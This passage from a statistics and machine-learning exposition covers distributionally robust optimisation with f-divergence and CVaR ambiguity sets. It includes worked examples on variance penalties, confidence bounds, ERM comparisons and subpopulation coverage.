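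*Flexible risk design using bi-directional dispersion* (2022) demonstrates the same one-sidedness on simulated losses. It flipped skewed, mean-zero distributions so that the long tail pointed towards low losses instead of high ones. With the tail sensitivity set high enough, the flip sharply lowered both the χ² worst case and the exponentially weighted risk, although the mean stayed at zero. This asymmetry can be a flaw in some uses, but it is what the modeller wants when very low losses on easy examples can't make up for failures on hard ones.

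The dual for KL also reduces to one variable, but the one that drops out is $\eta$. Since $f^*(s) = e^s - 1$, the best $\eta$ is $\lambda\log\big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\big)$, and what remains is

$$\inf_{\lambda > 0}\Big\{\lambda\rho + \lambda\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\Big)\Big\}.$$

There is no cut-off here. Low losses still count, just not by much.

### A price in place of a radius

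Instead of limiting the divergence, one can let the opponent choose any weights and charge a price $\lambda$ for each unit of divergence:

$$\sup_q\Big\{\sum_i q_i\ell_i - \lambda D_f(q)\Big\}.$$

This is the penalised form, and for KL it has an explicit solution. Under the exponential weights, $\log(nq_i)$ equals $\ell_i/\lambda$ minus the logarithm of the average of $e^{\ell/\lambda}$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(nq_i)$ under the new weights. Multiplying it by $\lambda$ and subtracting it from the average loss cancels the losses and leaves the log-mean-exponential

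$$\lambda\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\Big).$$

*Risk-Entropic Flow Matching* (2025) uses this formula as a training loss for a generative model and describes it as running smoothly between the mean loss and a soft maximum. Its parameter is the inverse of the penalty coefficient used here. A very large coefficient leaves the weights nearly equal, and as the coefficient goes to zero the formula approaches the highest loss. With a coefficient of 2, the five losses give about 2.48, which is the reweighted average loss of 2.91 minus a penalty of 2 × 0.215. *Flexible risk design using bi-directional dispersion* notes that the formula's value is also the break-even loss $\eta$. The examples with losses 3 and 4 therefore gain weight, and the others lose it.

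For χ² with the same $\lambda$, the penalised value is $3 - 2\times 0.25 = 2.5$. For any weights $q$, the average loss is at most this value plus $\lambda D_f(q)$. The worst-case risk bounds the loss only over a given ball, whereas this bound covers shifts of any size, so the modeller doesn't have to decide in advance how large a shift to prepare for. The bound does get looser as the shift grows.

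For a single model, a penalty coefficient and a radius can produce identical weights. In the example, a χ² penalty coefficient of 2 matches a radius of 0.25. But this match depends on the losses, which change during training. If all five losses double, a radius of 0.25 produces the same weights as before and a worst-case risk of 6. A coefficient of 2 now gives a divergence of about 0.53 and puts zero weight on the two easiest examples. If the losses halve instead, a coefficient of 2 gives a divergence of only 0.0625. So as a model's losses shrink, a fixed coefficient keeps the weights closer to uniform.

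*Risk-Entropic Flow Matching* treats minimising the penalised loss as equivalent to minimising the worst case over a KL ball, but the equivalence does not always hold. For any loss function, a model that solves the constrained problem with a positive multiplier $\lambda$ at the optimum also solves the penalised problem with that $\lambda$. A model that solves the penalised problem also solves the constrained problem for some radius if the loss is convex in $\theta$, but may not for a neural network. In both cases, one learns the matching $\lambda$ or radius only after solving the problem.

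Levy and colleagues smooth CVaR by keeping its cap on the weights and adding a penalty on the KL divergence. At $\alpha = 0.4$ and a penalty coefficient of 1, the five weights become about 0.02, 0.04, 0.12, 0.32 and 0.50, where plain CVaR has 0, 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The smoothed weights change gradually with the losses instead of jumping when two examples swap ranks, which helps with gradient-based training.

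### How much weight a rare high loss can get

In the five-loss example the choice of divergence barely matters. At a radius of 0.25 the worst-case risk is 2.97 for KL, 3.00 for χ² and 2.98 for the Cressie-Read divergence with $k = 4$. The differences are much larger when high losses are rare, because the worst case then involves very large ratios, where the functions $f_k$ differ widely.

Suppose a share $p$ of the examples has a high loss and the rest have a common low one. Multiplying that share by $t$ costs a divergence of

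$$p\,f(t) + (1-p)\,f\Big(\frac{1-pt}{1-p}\Big),$$

and the opponent raises $t$ until the cost reaches $\rho$. For χ² the new share is $p + \sqrt{2\rho p(1-p)}$. (This is why a radius of about 0.24 could lift the hard examples from 5% to 20% in the three-model example.) For other divergences, *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and $f$-divergence* (2021) describes the worst-case probability of a rare event through the inverse of $f$. Roughly, $t$ is the ratio at which $f$ reaches $\rho/p$, so a faster-growing $f$ means a smaller $t$. The table shows the highest share the opponent can reach.

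| Ambiguity set | High losses are 0.1% of the data | High losses are 0.001% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| KL, radius 0.25 | 7.4% | 3.5% |
| Cressie-Read, k = 1.5, radius 0.25 | 3.9% | 0.73% |
| χ² (k = 2), radius 0.25 | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| Cressie-Read, k = 4, radius 0.25 | 0.74% | 0.023% |
| CVaR, α = 0.4 | 0.25% | 0.0025% |

CVaR had the highest value in the five-loss table but gives the high losses the least weight here, because it never multiplies a share by more than 2.5. KL gives them the most. When the high losses become a hundred times rarer, their share halves under KL but falls by a factor of ten under χ². Putting all the weight on one example out of 1,000 requires a radius of 499.5 under χ² but 6.9 under KL.

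Duchi and Namkoong say that the ball shrinks and the worst-case risk falls as $k$ rises. The table fits this pattern, but the pattern doesn't always hold at a fixed radius. A higher $k$ penalises large ratios more and ratios below 1 slightly less, so with evenly spread losses the worst-case risk can rise with $k$, as it does from KL to χ² in the five-loss example.

The same growth determines whether the worst-case risk is finite when the ball surrounds the population rather than a sample. For $k > 1$, Duchi and Namkoong require the loss to have a finite moment of order $k_*$, which for χ² means a finite second moment. For KL they require the moment generating function $\mathbb{E}[e^{s\ell}]$ to be finite for some $s > 0$. Many ordinary heavy-tailed losses fail that condition.

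Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015), in *What's in a ball?*, showed that a KL ball around a lognormal distribution contains distributions with an infinite mean, so the worst case is infinite. Shrinking the radius doesn't help, because a small ball provably contains the same range of tails as a large one. Polynomial divergences (the Cressie-Read divergences with $k > 1$) can instead exclude too much. Around a normal distribution, the heaviest-tailed members of such a ball are normal distributions with a slightly larger variance, so the ball leaves out the heavy tails that a risk manager may be most worried about. Kruse and colleagues proposed a family of divergences between the two. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) used extreme value theory to design ambiguity sets under which the worst-case tail risk grows at the same rate as the true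 tail risk.

With lognormal losses and a fixed KL radius, the training objective does not converge to a finite value as the sample grows, and a few extreme examples can dominate it. This is easy to miss because every worst-case risk is finite on a finite training set. A χ² ball avoids the problem for lognormal losses because their variance is finite, and at a radius of 0.25 it still raises the weight on a one-in-a-thousand loss to 2.3%. χ² is therefore a reasonable default if some losses are very high and the labels can be trusted.

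### The link to risk measures

Researchers in finance reached the same formulas while looking for ways to summarise an uncertain loss as a single number, its risk. A rule for assigning this number is called a coherent risk measure if it meets four conditions. If one loss is never lower than another, its risk is not lower either. Adding a fixed amount to the loss adds that amount to the risk. Multiplying the loss by a positive constant multiplies the risk by the same constant. The risk of two losses together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

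The worst-case expected loss over any fixed set of distributions meets all four coherence axioms. Conversely, under a mild continuity condition, every coherent risk measure is a worst-case expected loss over some set of distributions, a result Kuhn and colleagues attribute to Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath (1999) and Delbaen (2002). Choosing an ambiguity set therefore amounts to choosing a coherent risk measure, even for someone who has no doubts about the data distribution and simply dislikes high losses.

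Duchi and Namkoong cite a representation by Kusuoka which implies that the worst-case risk over an f-divergence ball is the highest value among certain mixtures of CVaRs at different levels. In the five-loss example, the χ² weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 come from putting 10% on CVaR at level 0.2, 20% on level 0.4, 30% on level 0.6 and 40% on level 0.8. Those four CVaRs are 4, 3.5, 3 and 2.5, and their weighted average is 3. A χ² ball therefore combines averages over several fractions of the worst losses, while CVaR at a single level averages over one fraction and so has a natural reading in terms of subpopulations.

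The penalised form is not coherent because it fails the scaling condition. With a χ² penalty coefficient of 2, doubling the five losses raises the penalised value from 2.5 to about 5.73, not to 5. Changing the units of the loss can therefore change which model the penalised form selects, unless one rescales the coefficient by the same factor.

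## Small radii: sampling error and the variance penalty

When the ball guards against sampling error, its radius shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so the opponent can change the weights only slightly. At that scale, every smooth divergence adds nearly the same penalty to the average loss, which depends only on the radius and the variance of the loss.

### The variance expansion

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, derive the penalty for χ² in a few lines. Write $\bar\ell$ for the average training loss, $\mathrm{Var}(\ell)$ for the variance of the loss over the training examples, and $u_i = q_i - 1/n$ for the opponent's change to the weight of example $i$. These changes sum to zero, so

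$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i = \bar\ell + \sum_i u_i(\ell_i - \bar\ell).$$

In terms of the changes, the radius constraint is $\sum_i u_i^2 \le 2\rho/n$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then limits the last sum to $\sqrt{2\rho/n}\times\sqrt{n\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$, which gives

$$\sup_{q:\,D_f(q)\le\rho}\sum_i q_i\ell_i \;\le\; \bar\ell + \sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}.$$

The opponent reaches this bound by making each change proportional to $\ell_i - \bar\ell$. The weights are then

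$$q_i = \frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \sqrt{2\rho}\;\frac{\ell_i - \bar\ell}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}}\right),$$

the same straight line as before. So the expansion is exact for χ² as long as the line gives no example a negative weight, which means that no training loss lies more than $1/\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations below the average. For the losses 0 to 4 at a radius of 0.25, it gives $2 + \sqrt{0.5\times 2} = 3$, as the weights did.

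Small radii make this condition easy to meet. With 1,000 examples and a radius of 0.00135 (a value used below), a loss would have to be 19 standard deviations below the average to violate it. If the opponent has to cut some weights to zero, the expansion slightly overstates the worst-case risk. For losses with a range of $M$, Duchi and Namkoong show that the true penalty lies between $\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)} - 2M\rho$ and $\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$. With $\rho$ proportional to $1/n$, the possible error shrinks like $1/n$, faster than the penalty, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

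Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016) prove in *Statistics of Robust Optimization* that the leading term is the same for every $f$ that has three derivatives near 1 and the same curvature at 1. (They set $f''(1) = 2$, so a radius of $\rho$ here is $2\rho$ in their units.) The next term depends on $f$. For model A from the three-model table, a radius of 0.00135 adds 0.0215 under χ² and 0.0223 under KL. The result does not cover CVaR, whose $f$ is flat around 1.

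### Why not penalise the variance directly?

If DRO with a small radius amounts to adding a multiple of the standard deviation, one could add it directly. Maurer and Pontil proposed this earlier, with guarantees similar to those of Duchi and Namkoong. But the standard deviation of a convex loss is generally not convex in $\theta$, so the direct objective can have several local minima, and there is no known dependable way to find the lowest. The worst-case risk is convex in $\theta$ whenever the loss is, because $\sum_i q_i\,\ell(\theta; x_i)$ is then convex for any fixed weights, and a maximum of convex functions is convex.

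The convex robust objective can equal the direct objective, which is not convex in general, because the direct objective stops being convex only where the two differ. Duchi and Namkoong plot the standard deviation of $|\theta - X|$ when $X$ is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. At $\theta = 0$ the average loss has a minimum while the standard deviation has a local peak. A calculation from this example shows that the peak outweighs the minimum, giving the direct objective a spurious local peak at zero, once $\rho$ exceeds about 0.194. Above the same radius, the opponent would do best to give the example at $X = 0$ a negative weight, if that were allowed.

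Negative weights cause a second problem, unrelated to convexity. If the loss on one example rises slightly, the direct objective changes by that rise times the straight-line weight above. When the weight is negative, the objective falls even though the model has got worse on an example it handles well. For example, suppose the losses are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the radius is 0.5, and a change to the model raises the first loss from 0 to 1 without changing the others. The direct objective falls from 3.41 to 3.37, because the losses are now less spread out. The worst-case risk is about 3.37 both before and after. Since the opponent's weights can't be negative, raising a loss can never reduce the worst-case risk.

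This second problem is rare with radii of order $1/n$ and ordinary non-negative losses. The main practical gain is convexity, which requires the loss itself to be convex. For a neural network, neither objective is convex.

### A valid bound from a ball that misses the truth

The worst-case risk over a χ² or KL ball around the training data can be a valid upper confidence bound on the expected loss under $P_0$, even when $P_0$ is continuous and therefore lies outside the ball. The bound holds if the ball contains some distribution whose expected loss is at least as high as the expected loss under $P_0$. A reweighting of the sample can easily meet this condition because it only has to match a single number, not the whole distribution.

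To see how large the ball has to be, take a model fixed before anyone draws the sample. The reweighted average losses available inside the ball form an interval, and by the variance expansion it runs roughly from $\bar\ell - \sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$ to $\bar\ell + \sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}$. The central limit theorem puts the true expected loss at about $\bar\ell + Z\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)/n}$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The variance cancels, and the upper end of the interval is high enough whenever $Z \le \sqrt{2n\rho}$. A standard normal variable is below 1.645 with probability 95%, so a one-sided 95% bound needs $2n\rho = 1.645^2 = 2.706$, or

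$$\rho = \frac{2.706}{2n}.$$

This method generalises Owen's empirical likelihood. Owen asked how much one must reweight a sample for its mean to equal a proposed value, and he rejected values that needed too much reweighting. He measured the reweighting by KL divergence with the two distributions swapped, which is the nonparametric likelihood ratio. Duchi and colleagues extend the theory to other smooth f-divergences. If $\rho^*$ is the smallest radius at which some reweighting reproduces the true expected loss, then $2n\rho^*$ converges to a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of $Z^2$. The limit is the same for all these divergences, including KL and χ², and doesn't depend on the unknown variance.

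Training complicates this because the model then depends on the sample. Duchi and colleagues show that the same radius still gives an upper bound on the lowest expected loss that any available model can reach. As $n$ grows, the minimised worst-case risk exceeds that loss with probability tending to exactly 95%, provided the best model is unique and some regularity conditions hold. For smooth problems with a fixed number of parameters, the trained model's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible value by about $1/n$. The margin in the bound is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so for large samples the bound also covers the trained model's expected loss.

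These are limits, and rare high losses can make them badly misleading. Suppose only 0.1% of the population is hard for model A. A sample of 1,000 then has about a 37% chance of containing no hard examples. In that case every training loss is 0.10, so the worst-case risk is also 0.10 at any radius, but the true expected loss is 0.1019. A nominal 95% bound therefore fails at least about 37% of the time, and no reweighting can fix these failures because the sample has no hard examples to reweight.

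### What different guarantees cost at n = 1,000

A more demanding approach is to make the ball large enough to contain $P_0$ itself, which is possible if the data take finitely many values. The required radius follows from a version of the same limit for several averages at once. For a single reweighting to reproduce $d$ expected losses, none of them a linear function of the others, the relevant quantile is that of a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. A distribution over 100 categories has 99 free probabilities, so $d = 99$ and the 95% quantile is about 123.2.

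| What the ball has to reproduce, with 95% confidence | $2n\rho$ | Margin at n = 1,000, in standard deviations of the loss | Model chosen in the three-model case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expected loss, upper bound only | 2.706 | 0.052 | A |
| Ten expected losses together | 18.3 | 0.135 | B |
| A whole distribution over 100 categories | 123.2 | 0.351 | B |

The margin for covering the whole distribution is nearly seven times the margin for one expected loss. The larger margin can also change which model is chosen. The objective is lower for A at the smallest radius (0.217, against 0.225 for B) but lower for B at the largest (0.251, against 0.340 for A). If the distribution does not shift, choosing B raises the average loss by the same 0.025 as before.

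The larger radius is useful because a ball that contains $P_0$ gives a bound for all models at once. But the margin grows with the number of categories, and most of that protection is against errors that no model under consideration is sensitive to. Lam (2021), reviewing calibration methods in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, likewise notes that setting the radius by coverage is conservative, since a smaller one is enough to bound the expected loss of the solution.

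The quantile 123.2 comes from a large-sample limit, so it may be less accurate in small samples. Balsubramani (2026), in *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events*, computed exact coverage for distributions over three to five categories, with samples of 10 to 80. He measured divergence in Owen's direction, in which a ball can include distributions that give probability to categories missing from the sample. With four or five equally likely categories and only 10 observations, a ball with the chi-squared radius for 95% coverage contained the true distribution 92% of the time. By 80 observations, coverage was within one percentage point of the exact calculation.

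The method of types gives an alternative radius. It bounds the failure probability at every sample size by counting the possible sets of category frequencies. For $K$ categories and a failure probability of $\delta$, the radius is $(\log(1/\delta) + K\log(n+1))/n$. Balsubramani found that this radius was 2.5 to 5.5 times the exact one and that its coverage was at least 99.99% when the target was 95%. For 100 categories and 1,000 examples, the formula gives about 0.69, more than ten times the chi-squared value of 0.062. The chi-squared radius therefore seems much better, although Balsubramani's calculations stop well short of 100 categories.

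He also split the exponent of the failure probability into two parts: how far the average failing sample drifts from the population, and the dependence among observations that comes from looking only at failing samples. With equally likely categories the drift is zero, and in his skewed example dependence still makes up at least 88% of the exponent. Samples that fall outside the ball therefore have little or no preferred direction. Because a single model's loss is sensitive to only one direction, covering all directions requires a much larger ball than bounding one expected loss.

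Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, in *From Data to Decisions* (2021), instead require the probability of underestimating an expected cost to fall exponentially with the number of examples $n$, roughly like $e^{-rn}$ for a chosen rate $r$. As Balsubramani summarises their result, the worst case over a relative-entropy (KL) ball of radius $r$ is the least conservative estimate that meets this requirement. This is a strong argument for KL balls, but the requirement is strict. With $r = 0.01$ and 1,000 examples, the failure probability is roughly $e^{-10}$, or one in 22,000, and the margin is about 0.14 standard deviations. With 10,000 examples, the margin is the same and the failure probability is roughly $e^{-100}$. Someone content with a 5% chance of failure would let the radius shrink as data accumulate.

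### Does the trained model generalise better?

So far the benefit has been a trustworthy upper bound on the loss. A stronger claim is that minimising the bound gives a model with a lower expected loss than ERM's on new data from the same distribution. Duchi and Namkoong make the best case for it. For bounded losses and radii of order $1/n$, they show that the DRO model $\hat\theta$ satisfies, with high probability,

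$$\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell(\hat\theta;X)] \;\le\; \inf_\theta\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\ell(\theta;X)] + 2\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_{P_0}(\ell(\theta;X))}\Big\} + C\rho,$$

where $C$ depends on the loss and the model class. If one of the best models also has a loss with very low variance, the square root nearly vanishes and DRO comes within order $1/n$ of the lowest possible loss. General guarantees for ERM are of order $1/\sqrt n$. They also construct a problem where the gap is real and not just a matter of looser bounds, with DRO converging at a rate of $\log n/n$ and ERM at $1/\sqrt n$.

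A hypothetical choice between two options shows how such a gain can arise. The steady option always has a loss of 0.5. The variable option has a loss of 0 or 1, and its expected loss is just above or just below 0.5. The data contain 1,000 examples, and DRO uses the one-sided 95% radius.

| Expected loss of the variable option | Better option | ERM chooses wrongly | DRO chooses wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
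| 0.51 | Steady | 26% of samples | 1% of samples |
| 0.49 | Variable | 26% of samples | 84% of samples |

DRO does much better in the first row because it does not select a model for an apparent advantage smaller than the noise. It does much worse in the second row for the same reason. The variance penalty amounts to a guess that models with less variable losses are better, which sampling theory does not guarantee.

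Duchi and Namkoong compared DRO with ERM in three experiments and report that, consistent with this pattern, DRO did better on harder problems with higher variance. In classification, it improved performance on rare classes and slightly reduced it on common ones. ERM tends to favour common classes over rare ones, so the gain on rare classes may matter more to a user than any change in the average.

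For smooth problems with plenty of data, Lam proves that the stronger claim fails. A trained model's optimality gap is its expected loss minus that of the best available model, $\theta^*$. Lam considers any method with a tuning parameter that shrinks to zero as the sample grows, where setting the parameter to zero gives ERM. Such methods include DRO with an f-divergence, DRO with some Wasserstein balls, and ordinary regularisation. He shows that, to leading order, ERM's optimality gap is at least as good as theirs under every non-decreasing convex measure of how bad a gap is. These measures include the average gap, the average squared gap, and any other criterion that penalises large gaps more than proportionally.

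The argument is fairly short. Near its minimum the expected loss is a quadratic bowl with curvature matrix $H$, so a model that misses $\theta^*$ by a vector $v$ has a gap of about $\frac{1}{2}v^\top H v$. ERM misses by about $Y/\sqrt n$, where $Y$ is a normal vector with mean zero. DRO misses by about $(Y + b)/\sqrt n$, where the fixed vector $b$ is the pull of the variance penalty when $\rho$ is proportional to $1/n$. Multiplied by $n$, the DRO gap is

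$$\tfrac{1}{2}Y^\top H Y + \tfrac{1}{2}b^\top H b + b^\top H Y.$$

The first term is ERM's gap. The second adds a fixed amount that is never negative. The third adds only variability, because $Y$ and $-Y$ are equally likely and so it averages to zero whatever the size of the first. DRO does not improve on ERM at any rate of shrinking the radius. If the radius shrinks faster than $1/n$, both extra terms vanish and DRO matches ERM, but if it shrinks more slowly, the second term dominates and DRO is worse.

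The cost can be large relative to ERM's gap and still small in absolute terms. Suppose the task is to predict an exponentially distributed quantity with mean 1 by a single number, under squared error. The best prediction is 1, with an expected loss of 1. From 1,000 examples, ERM returns the sample mean and has an expected loss of 1.0010 on average. The highest losses come from unusually large values, so DRO with the one-sided 95% radius predicts about 0.037 higher, and its expected loss is about 1.0024. That more than doubles the optimality gap, but adds only 0.14% to the loss. In return, the standard deviation of the loss falls from about 2.83 to 2.78. (This is an instance of the mean-variance trade-off that can also guide the choice of radius.)

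Lam's result is compatible with the well-known fact that, in ridge regression, the right penalty always reduces the expected squared error in large samples. Lam explains that this reduction is of order $1/n^2$, while the gap itself is of order $1/n$. The penalty also makes the gap vary by an amount of order $1/n^{3/2}$, which is much larger than the reduction.

The upper bound is still valid. Lam distinguishes a reliable estimate of a model's loss from a low loss, and grants that the estimate may matter more in high-stakes uses. But the bound can also be computed for a model trained by ERM. In a smooth problem with ample data and no expected shift, it therefore seems sensible to train by ERM and use a small ball only to report the bound. Training by DRO would give a slightly lower bound but a slightly higher expected loss.

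The theorem holds only if the number of parameters stays fixed while the sample grows. The trained model must respond smoothly to small changes in the data and in the radius, and the loss must curve smoothly upward around the best model (or the best model must lie on constraints that stay binding). The penalty must also pull the model in some direction. In the prediction example, it exerts no pull if the quantity is normally distributed, because high losses are then equally common on both sides, and the theorem does not settle the comparison.

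Outside these conditions, other methods can do better than ERM. The choice between two options is one such case, because a small change in the data can switch the answer. Lam cites Duchi and Namkoong for non-smooth problems where χ² DRO improves the rate from $1/\sqrt n$ to $1/n$. He also lists small samples, where some specialised methods for inventory problems do better than ERM at every sample size, and high-dimensional problems with sparse solutions, where penalties such as the lasso help and certain Wasserstein balls have the same effect. When many related problems are solved at once, shrinking their solutions towards a common value can also help.

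The theorem also covers only performance on the distribution that produced the data, so it does not apply after a distribution shift. It is of little use for large neural networks, which often have more parameters than training examples and many different minimisers of the training loss. For these networks, neither Lam's theorem nor the variance expansion can establish whether a small radius lowers the average loss on new data.

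## Fixed radii: protecting subpopulations and what it costs on average

Protecting a small group within the data requires a radius that stays fixed as the sample grows, just as guarding against a shift does. More data doesn't remove the resulting increase in average loss, so one needs to know which groups a given radius covers and how much covering them raises that loss.

### The worst subpopulation of a given size

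CVaR's coverage is the simplest to describe. If a group makes up a share $\beta$ of the population, the probability ratio of its distribution to the whole population's is $1/\beta$ on its members and 0 on everyone else. The ambiguity set for CVaR at level $\alpha$ contains every distribution whose ratios are at most $1/\alpha$, so it includes the distribution of every group with a share of at least $\alpha$.

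The converse also holds. If the ratios of a distribution $Q$ never exceed $1/\alpha$, then $\alpha Q$ never exceeds $P_0$, and what remains is a multiple of some other distribution $R$:

$$P_0 = \alpha Q + (1-\alpha) R.$$

The population is then a mixture in which $Q$ has share $\alpha$, so CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the expected loss on the worst subpopulation with that share, as Duchi and Namkoong explain. Nobody has to label this subpopulation, or even know that it exists.

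The worst subpopulation needn't be a recognisable group, though. Suppose two groups each make up half the population, and in each group half the examples have a loss of 0 and half have a loss of 1. Each group has an average loss of 0.5, but CVaR at level 0.5 is 1, because it averages only the high-loss examples from both groups. The bound still holds for the two groups, but it is twice as high as it needs to be. When losses vary a lot within every group, CVaR mostly measures that variation rather than differences between groups.

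### From radius to share

A divergence ball doesn't cap the ratios, so finding the groups it contains takes a short calculation. A group with share $\beta$ has the ratio $1/\beta$ on a fraction $\beta$ of the population and 0 on the rest, which gives a χ² divergence of

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big[\beta\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}-1\Big)^2 + (1-\beta)\Big] = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}-1\Big).$$

This is at most $\rho$ when $\beta \ge 1/(1+2\rho)$. A χ² ball of radius 50 therefore contains every subpopulation with a share of at least 1/101, or about 1%. For KL, the same calculation gives a divergence of $\log(1/\beta)$, so a radius of $\log(1/\alpha)$ covers every share from $\alpha$ upwards. For a general Cressie-Read exponent $k > 1$, the smallest share covered is

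$$p_k = (1 + k(k-1)\rho)^{-1/(k-1)}.$$

| Smallest share covered | KL radius | Radius for k = 1.5 | χ² radius (k = 2) | Radius for k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 20% | 1.61 | 1.65 | 2 | 10.3 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 2.88 | 4.5 | 83 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 12 | 49.5 | 83,333 |

A radius therefore means little without the name of its divergence. Even the balls in one row of the table aren't equivalent, because each contains other distributions besides the subpopulations it has to cover. If a high loss occurs in 0.1% of cases, CVaR at level 0.01 lets the opponent raise that share to 10%, while a χ² ball of radius 49.5 allows about 32%. The χ² worst case is never lower than CVaR at the matching level, and it can be much higher. Duchi and Namkoong say it is challenging to link a divergence radius precisely to the size of a subpopulation.

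A radius that covers a moderate rise in a group's share can be far too small to cover the group by itself. In the three-model example, a χ² radius of about 0.24 let the opponent raise the hard examples from 5% to 20% of the data. But that ball contains a subpopulation by itself only if it makes up at least about 68% of the data. Bounding the hard group's own loss requires a radius of 9.5. DRO then picks model C, whose average loss of 0.50 is 0.305 above ERM's, compared with 0.025 for model B. The loss on hard examples falls from 0.60 under B to 0.50 under C, which is a poor trade unless the hard group deserves far more weight than its share of the data.

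### The price of each step

A smaller problem shows how the exchange changes as protection increases. The task is to estimate a single number $\theta$ under squared loss, when 90% of the data are at 0 and 10% are at 1. The average loss is

$$0.9\,\theta^2 + 0.1\,(1-\theta)^2 = 0.09 + (\theta - 0.1)^2,$$

so ERM returns the mean, 0.1. With CVaR at level $\alpha$, the opponent can multiply the minority's share by $1/\alpha$, and the best answer is the mean of the reweighted data, $0.1/\alpha$. This holds until the estimate reaches 0.5, halfway between the two groups.

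| CVaR level | Estimate | Average loss | Majority loss | Minority loss | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ERM) | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Going from level 1 to level 0.5 raises the average loss by 0.01 and lowers the minority's loss by 0.17, which is 17 times as much. The ratio falls to 3.5 for the step to 0.25 and to about 1.6 for the last step. The first step raises the average loss so little because the average loss is flat at its minimum. A small move away from the ERM solution raises the average loss in proportion to the square of the move, while the minority's loss falls in proportion to the move itself. The same holds for any smooth loss where ERM has not already found the best model for the minority.

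Below level 0.2 nothing changes, because an estimate above 0.5 would give the majority the higher loss. At level 0.25 the worst-case risk column gives a bound of 0.24, but the minority's loss is 0.36. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the bound applies only to groups that make up at least 25% of the data, and the minority makes up 10%.

A χ² ball can raise the average loss considerably more than CVaR does for the same nominal coverage. CVaR at level 0.5 and a χ² ball of radius 0.5 both cover every subpopulation with at least half the data. But the χ² ball lets the opponent raise the minority's share from 10% to 40%, while CVaR only allows 20%. The χ² estimate is therefore 0.4, with an average loss of 0.18, compared with 0.10 for CVaR. Someone who cares only about groups above a known size should probably use CVaR, though χ² also offers some protection to smaller groups.

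Duchi and Namkoong prove a more general version of the move towards the midpoint. In their model, each of several hidden groups produces data with normal noise around its own centre. At level 1, the CVaR estimate is the overall mean. As the level goes to zero, the estimate approaches the point that minimises the largest distance to any group centre, which is the point one would choose to minimise the worst group's loss if the groups were known. They show a similar limit for linear regression, under extra conditions on the groups. These limits hold for the population, but with a finite sample and a very small level, the estimate depends on a handful of extreme examples.

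### When there is no trade-off

The two groups in the example want different answers. Sometimes a single model is the best one for every part of the loss distribution, and then protection costs nothing on average. Suppose that for some $\theta^*$, every other $\theta$ and every threshold $t$,

$$P_0\big(\ell(\theta^*; X) \ge t\big) \;\le\; P_0\big(\ell(\theta; X) \ge t\big).$$

For any threshold, losses above it are then least likely under $\theta^*$. The worst-case risk over a divergence ball depends only on the distribution of the losses, and it can't fall when that distribution shifts upwards. So $\theta^*$ minimises both the average loss and the worst-case risk for every f-divergence and radius.

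Duchi and Namkoong give linear regression as the main case. Let $Y = X^\top\theta^* + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ is symmetric around zero and has a single peak, whatever the value of $X$. Wrong parameters shift the prediction away from the centre of the noise. Any such shift makes large errors more likely, because an interval of a given width contains the most probability when it is centred on the peak. With standard normal noise, for instance, an error larger than 2 occurs 4.6% of the time under the right prediction and 7.3% of the time if the prediction is off by 0.5. Ordinary least squares is also the robust solution when $X$ and $Y$ are jointly normal with mean zero, since it minimises the variance of the prediction error.

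These conditions are strong, and skewed noise breaks them. In the earlier prediction example, the quantity was exponentially distributed and DRO's estimate moved towards the long tail. A hidden group with a different relationship between $X$ and $Y$ also breaks them. A linear model that leaves out an important interaction has such groups almost by definition, and those are the cases in which people want DRO.

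Even when the population has no trade-off between average and worst-case loss, DRO training can waste data. Duchi and Namkoong mention that the robust estimate may be less efficient than least squares, and one can calculate the loss of efficiency for the mean of a normal distribution. At a χ² radius of 1, which covers subpopulations that make up at least a third of the population, the opponent's weights are proportional to the squared errors. In large samples the DRO estimate then behaves like the value that minimises the sum of fourth powers of the errors. Its variance is 5/3 that of the sample mean, so it needs 67% more data for the same precision and has no benefit here.

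### How much data a fixed radius needs

That is a mild case, because normal tails are light. The general problem is that a worst-case risk depends on the highest losses, and a sample contains few of them. For losses between 0 and $M$ and a fixed radius, Duchi and Namkoong bound how far the trained model's worst-case risk around $P_0$ lies above the lowest achievable one. For a given model class, the excess shrinks, up to logarithmic factors, at the rate

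$$n^{-1/\max(k_*,\,2)}, \qquad k_* = \frac{k}{k-1}.$$

Halving the error takes four times as much data for χ², where $k_* = 2$ and the rate is $n^{-1/2}$. It takes eight times as much for $k = 1.5$, where $k_* = 3$ and the rate is $n^{-1/3}$, and 32 times as much for $k = 1.25$. Raising $k$ above 2 doesn't improve on $n^{-1/2}$, which is also the rate for estimating an ordinary average.

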